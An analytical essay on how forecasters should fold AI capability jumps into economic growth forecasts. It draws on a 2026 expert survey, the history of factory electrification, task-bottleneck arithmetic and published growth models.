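Karger, Kuusela and colleagues ran that survey between October 2025 and February 2026 and reported it in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Their final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts they contacted finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the answers, which made little difference.

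Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it handles almost all such jobs that take five days, and robo-taxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI does the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

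Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14.0%, the moderate one 47.4% and the slow one 38.6%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The AI experts (company employees and policy researchers) also considered the rapid scenario the least likely of the three, and the middle half of their estimates for it ranged from 5% to 20%.

| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2045–2049, if rapid |
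|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The Faster, Please! newsletter post *AI's phony war?* observes that economists and technologists mostly agree when both have to give numbers, except where it matters most. The table supports this, since the groups differ by at most half a percentage point overall but by nearly two points in their forecasts for the late 2040s after rapid AI progress. Even in that case, no group's median is far above the 4.06% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

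The figures for 2025–2029 are five-year averages, which can hide a late rise in growth, and AI might not reach the rapid scenario until the end of the period. Growth of 2.4% for four years and 6.9% in the fifth would also average 3.3%. The scenarios also describe a level of ability but not how AI reaches it, so the answers don't show whether a respondent expected a jump.

A forecaster can still use the survey to see which of her estimates matters most. Suppose she expects growth of 3.5% after rapid progress and 2.3% otherwise. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, her average forecast is about 2.5%. Doubling that chance raises the average only to 2.6%. But if she keeps the chance at 14% and expects growth of 15% after rapid progress, the average rises to 4.1%. Giving more weight to a capability jump hardly changes her growth forecast unless she also expects the jump to transform the economy.

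### Forty years of electric factories

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason for modest growth, and many compared AI with electricity. The economic historian Paul David described electricity's adoption in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Central power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share reached about half only around 1920. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, roughly forty years after the first stations opened.

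In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Many early adopters of electric motors replaced only the engine and kept the shafts, which saved relatively little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new factories, and owners had little reason to scrap old ones that still worked. A sudden improvement in motors in 1890 would probably have done little for output, which was limited by the layout of the factories.

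Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson raise the added problem of measurement in "The Productivity J-Curve" (2021). Firms that adopt a new general technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and reorganisation, and the national accounts mostly don't count the results as investment. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to 90. Later the ten return to production, and the 100 workers make 120 units. Measured productivity traces a J on a graph, first dropping by 10% and then rising by a third, although the real improvement is 20%.

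The three economists estimated that counting such investment in computer hardware and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. So for some years after a capability jump, the economic data might show no gain or even a decline, and the later recovery could look more sudden than the change in how firms work.

### The work that AI cannot do

Even instant adoption would leave a limit, because production usually needs many different tasks. Let h be the share of working time that goes to tasks AI can't do, and let A be how many times faster AI makes the rest. If the firm needs all the tasks in fixed proportions, and people move freely to whatever work remains, then

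output multiple = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/A)

| Share of the work AI can do | Output if AI is 10 times as fast | If 1,000 times as fast | If infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

In an economy where AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast as people, making AI a hundred times faster still at those tasks would raise output by only 39%. Extending AI to 99% of the work at the old speed would multiply output by about two and a half. The share of work a jump affects therefore matters much more for economic growth than the size of the speedup, and a huge gain on one benchmark could add very little to growth.

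Lighting is an extreme historical case. The economist Diane Coyle notes in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) that people had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but less than half a second by the late twentieth. The economy grew far less than this gain of more than 20,000 times, because people need only so much light. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British output, and printing 0.5%. As AI becomes cheap, Coyle expects its share of output to shrink in the same way and value to move to human relationships and trust.

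Her examples are convincing for technologies that do one kind of work. For AI, they assume the point in dispute, because they depend on there being a large category of valuable work that AI can't do. Software is about 2% of American output, so by the formula, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. The gain would be much larger if the software could also produce much of the other 98%.

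### When the machine can do the rest

People who expect much faster growth argue that electrification may be a poor guide to AI, because AI could remove the causes of the delay as well as add to what firms can do. An electric motor couldn't design a new factory or train its staff, but a capable AI system might plan the reorganisation, write the software and teach the workers. It also runs on computers and networks that firms already have. If AI can do research too, it could help automate the tasks it can't yet do.

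Early AI sales partly support allowing more for jumps in economic forecasts. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales had reached $100 billion a year by July 2026, only a few years after their first popular products. But that is less than a tenth of a percent of world output, and a company can buy AI more easily than it can reorganize around it. A hospital also can't let software sign prescriptions just because it can explain how to do so safely.

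The bottleneck formula shows how ordinary growth could become explosive without any leap in technology, for example if AI costs nothing to run, works almost instantly, and takes over another 2% of the original work every year.

| Years since the start | Work AI already does | Growth in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 25 | 50% | 4% |
| 40 | 80% | 11% |
| 45 | 90% | 25% |

Automation advances at a constant pace, but each step removes a larger share of the remaining work. Moving from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by ten, as much as moving from zero to 90% does. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly concludes that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of these bottlenecks.

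### Assumptions that separate 4% from an explosion

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this reasoning into a full model of growth based on the record of American automation. They find that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation therefore helps growth mainly by shifting work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to Princeton's (2026) summary of a talk about the model, automation accounts for around half of past growth.

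Their results depend heavily on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well tasks can replace one another. At zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, as in the formula above. At one, more work by machines can make up for less work by people, without limit. If AI did 80% of the work 1,000 times as fast, output would rise fivefold at an elasticity of zero and about 250-fold at one. Jones and Tonetti assume a value below one, a case they call weak links. They also assume that people automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, on average, and these tend to be tasks people do slowly, such as long calculations.

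In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) reports that output is 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100, a result that seems modest to technologists. The 4% gain adds less than 0.3 percentage points a year. In this version, AI already helps produce new ideas as well as goods, so automating research isn't enough to bring an early explosion. Research has its own bottlenecks, such as slow experiments.

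Other settings of the same model give very different results. In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere", annual growth reaches 13% by 2040. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor considers even this too slow and expects at least 30% by then, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones allows for. In some simulations growth passes 20% and heads towards infinity.

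| Assumption | Growth stays ordinary for decades if | Growth becomes explosive sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution between tasks | people remain essential for some tasks | machines can easily make up for missing human work |
| Breadth of automation | AI leaves a stubborn share of work to people | AI soon does nearly everything, including physical work |
| Pace of automation | it continues much as in the past | it is far faster |
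| Production of ideas | research keeps needing slow human steps | machines can do nearly all of it |

The model's historical basis supports the first of these assumptions, because past data contain information about how tasks fit together. It is a weakness for the third, because no earlier machine could learn many kinds of work, so past data provide much less information about how fast such a machine would spread. A forecaster who expects a missing insight to make AI much more general should change the breadth and pace of automation in her model, not just add a few points to productivity.

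### Tom Cunningham's comparison of growth forecasts

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points a year, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30, from Epoch AI's GATE model. Forecasts from Goldman Sachs, from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, and from Korinek and Donghyun Suh fall between these two.

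| Forecast | Work affected | Addition to yearly growth, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks within ten years | 0.07 |
| Goldman Sachs | up to a quarter of current work | 1.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | cognitive workers become 30% more productive | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh | all tasks within 20 years | 18 |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | most tasks within two decades | 30 |

The last two numbers are total growth rates, so the additions to growth are a few points smaller. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, also said he didn't expect American growth to average 30% over the following ten years. Even so, the estimates depend heavily on assumptions about what AI can do. Korinek, for example, gets 2.8 in one paper and 18 in another under different assumptions.

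Acemoglu's figure is easy to reproduce. He takes 20% of tasks as exposed to AI and expects firms to automate 23% of those profitably within ten years, which gives 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labour costs on them, and labour accounts for 57% of the total cost:

0.046 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates a 0.71% gain in productivity over the decade. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses his framework but lets the models keep improving. In its experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, each year of model progress cut the time needed by 8%. Assuming also that automation stays profitable, it estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, nearly thirty times Acemoglu's. Neither calculation includes a jump, so an economic forecast that holds AI at its present level can be badly wrong just by ignoring the baseline trend, a much simpler mistake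 than ignoring breakthroughs.

In Karger and colleagues' survey, respondents disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they expected different growth in the same AI scenario, rather than because they assigned different probabilities to the scenarios. This is evidence against the view, which Karger and colleagues attribute to Cunningham, that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will advance. Respondents also differed more within each group than between groups.

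The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Cunningham compared papers with very different assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues gave everyone the same descriptions. The survey's scenarios also stop at 2030, so a forecast for 2050 includes a guess about another twenty years of AI progress. Two people who accept the rapid scenario might still disagree about whether robots can do nearly all physical work by 2045, and Karger and colleagues would count that as a disagreement about economics.

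### Whether starting beliefs drive the dispute

Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), whose author is sceptical of explosive growth, offers a different explanation. It begins with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, which asked participants for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster initially said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. After months of exchanging arguments, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the experts' was still 25%.

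The institute then arranged an adversarial collaboration in which 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to state the other side's case in a way that side would accept. Their forecasts still didn't converge. The project was about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, so it is only indirect evidence about growth. Asterisk concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak, and that people's views come mostly from starting beliefs that they built up over a lifetime and that have little direct connection to AI.

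Under Bayes' rule, if both groups agree on how strong a piece of evidence is, it should multiply their odds by the same factor. Evidence that favours explosive growth by 3 to 1 would move 5% to 14% and 25% to 50%, leaving the groups far apart. At 100 to 1, they would reach 84% and 97%, close to agreement. The lack of convergence therefore suggests that nobody had strong evidence that the other side accepted.

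But starting beliefs don't explain why only one group changed its forecast. A drop from 5% to 2.5% roughly halves the odds. If the AI experts had given the same arguments the same weight, their forecast would have dropped from 25% to about 14%. It didn't change, so the groups probably also disagreed about what the arguments showed. This is a rough test, because individual forecasts can change a lot without changing the median, and participants had dozens of other questions to answer.

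The later survey partly supports the essay, since people who imagined the same AI scenario still expected quite different growth. It also suggests that the division into two camps is too simple, because the median AI expert expected 5.3% growth in the late 2040s after rapid progress, much closer to the economists' 3.5% than to 30%. Strong evidence can change minds about AI capability, as METR's report on Anthropic did in November. Growth data will take longer to settle the disagreement, because growth could stay ordinary for many years under both camps' forecasts.

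### Two centuries or ten thousand years

People start with different beliefs partly because they look at different periods of history. American output per person has grown by around 2% a year since the late nineteenth century, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers. Someone who relies on this record will see AI as the latest of many inventions that kept growth going without raising it. But growth was close to zero for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, so people who look further back know that the pace can change completely.

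Even a crude base rate depends heavily on the period chosen. Counting farming and industry as two breaks in about 10,000 years gives 0.02% a year, or a 1.5% chance of another between 2022 and 2100. Counting one break in the last 300 years gives a 23% chance, but this is biased upwards because the period starts shortly before the break. The two results are close to the superforecasters' 2.5% and the AI experts' 25%, although there is no evidence that either group calculated this way.

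Modern steady growth is weaker evidence against a break than it looks. If breaks came at random once every 300 years on average, 61% of 150-year periods would contain none. But 15% growth in a year is a demanding test, and the world economy has never come near it. China grew around 10% a year for about three decades, which shows that factories, power stations and cities can be built that fast, but it was largely catching up with technology that existed elsewhere.

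The longer record also gives little support for a sudden leap in output. The economic historians Nick Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1760 to 1780 and by 1.9% a year from 1801 to 1831. The Industrial Revolution, the greatest break in economic history, was therefore a rise in the growth rate that took about half a century to develop. Forecasters who consider it the right precedent for AI should give more weight to a lasting rise in the growth rate, and only a little more to an abrupt jump in the level of output.

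### Carrying a capability jump into a growth forecast

Economic forecasts should allow more for jumps in their upper tail, but their central figure needs to change very little. Suppose the forecaster who gives rapid progress a 14% chance thinks that, in one in five of those cases, AI takes over nearly all work and growth reaches 15% a year. She still expects growth of 3.5% in the other four and 2.3% if progress is not rapid. Growth of 15% then has a probability of only 2.8%, and her most likely growth rate is still 2.3%.

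Over twenty years, though, an economy growing at 15% becomes about 16 times as large, while one growing at 2.3% becomes 1.6 times as large. Although she gives the faster case only a 2.8% chance, it contributes more than a fifth of her average forecast for output in year twenty. A finance ministry can ignore that case when planning next year's budget, but it probably matters to a pension fund or a government deciding how to tax labour and capital in the 2040s, and a median forecast would not show it.

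Some institutions already publish extreme scenarios beside ordinary ones. In *Who's right about AI*, Thornhill describes a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Its central forecast was that output per person would grow 2.1% a year for ten years, but it also charted a scenario in which humans go extinct and output falls to zero. Coyle reports that Anthropic's scenarios range from 2.4% growth to 15.4%, with 12% unemployment in the fastest. Such scenarios are most useful when they include probabilities, because readers can't otherwise tell whether forecasters consider 15% growth a serious possibility or an illustration.

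After a surprising AI result, forecasters should ask how much more of the economy's work AI can now do at an acceptable cost. A large gain on a mathematics test may barely change that share. Reliable robots that could work in any warehouse, kitchen or building site would increase it greatly, and forecasters should raise their growth forecasts well before the extra output appears in the national accounts.
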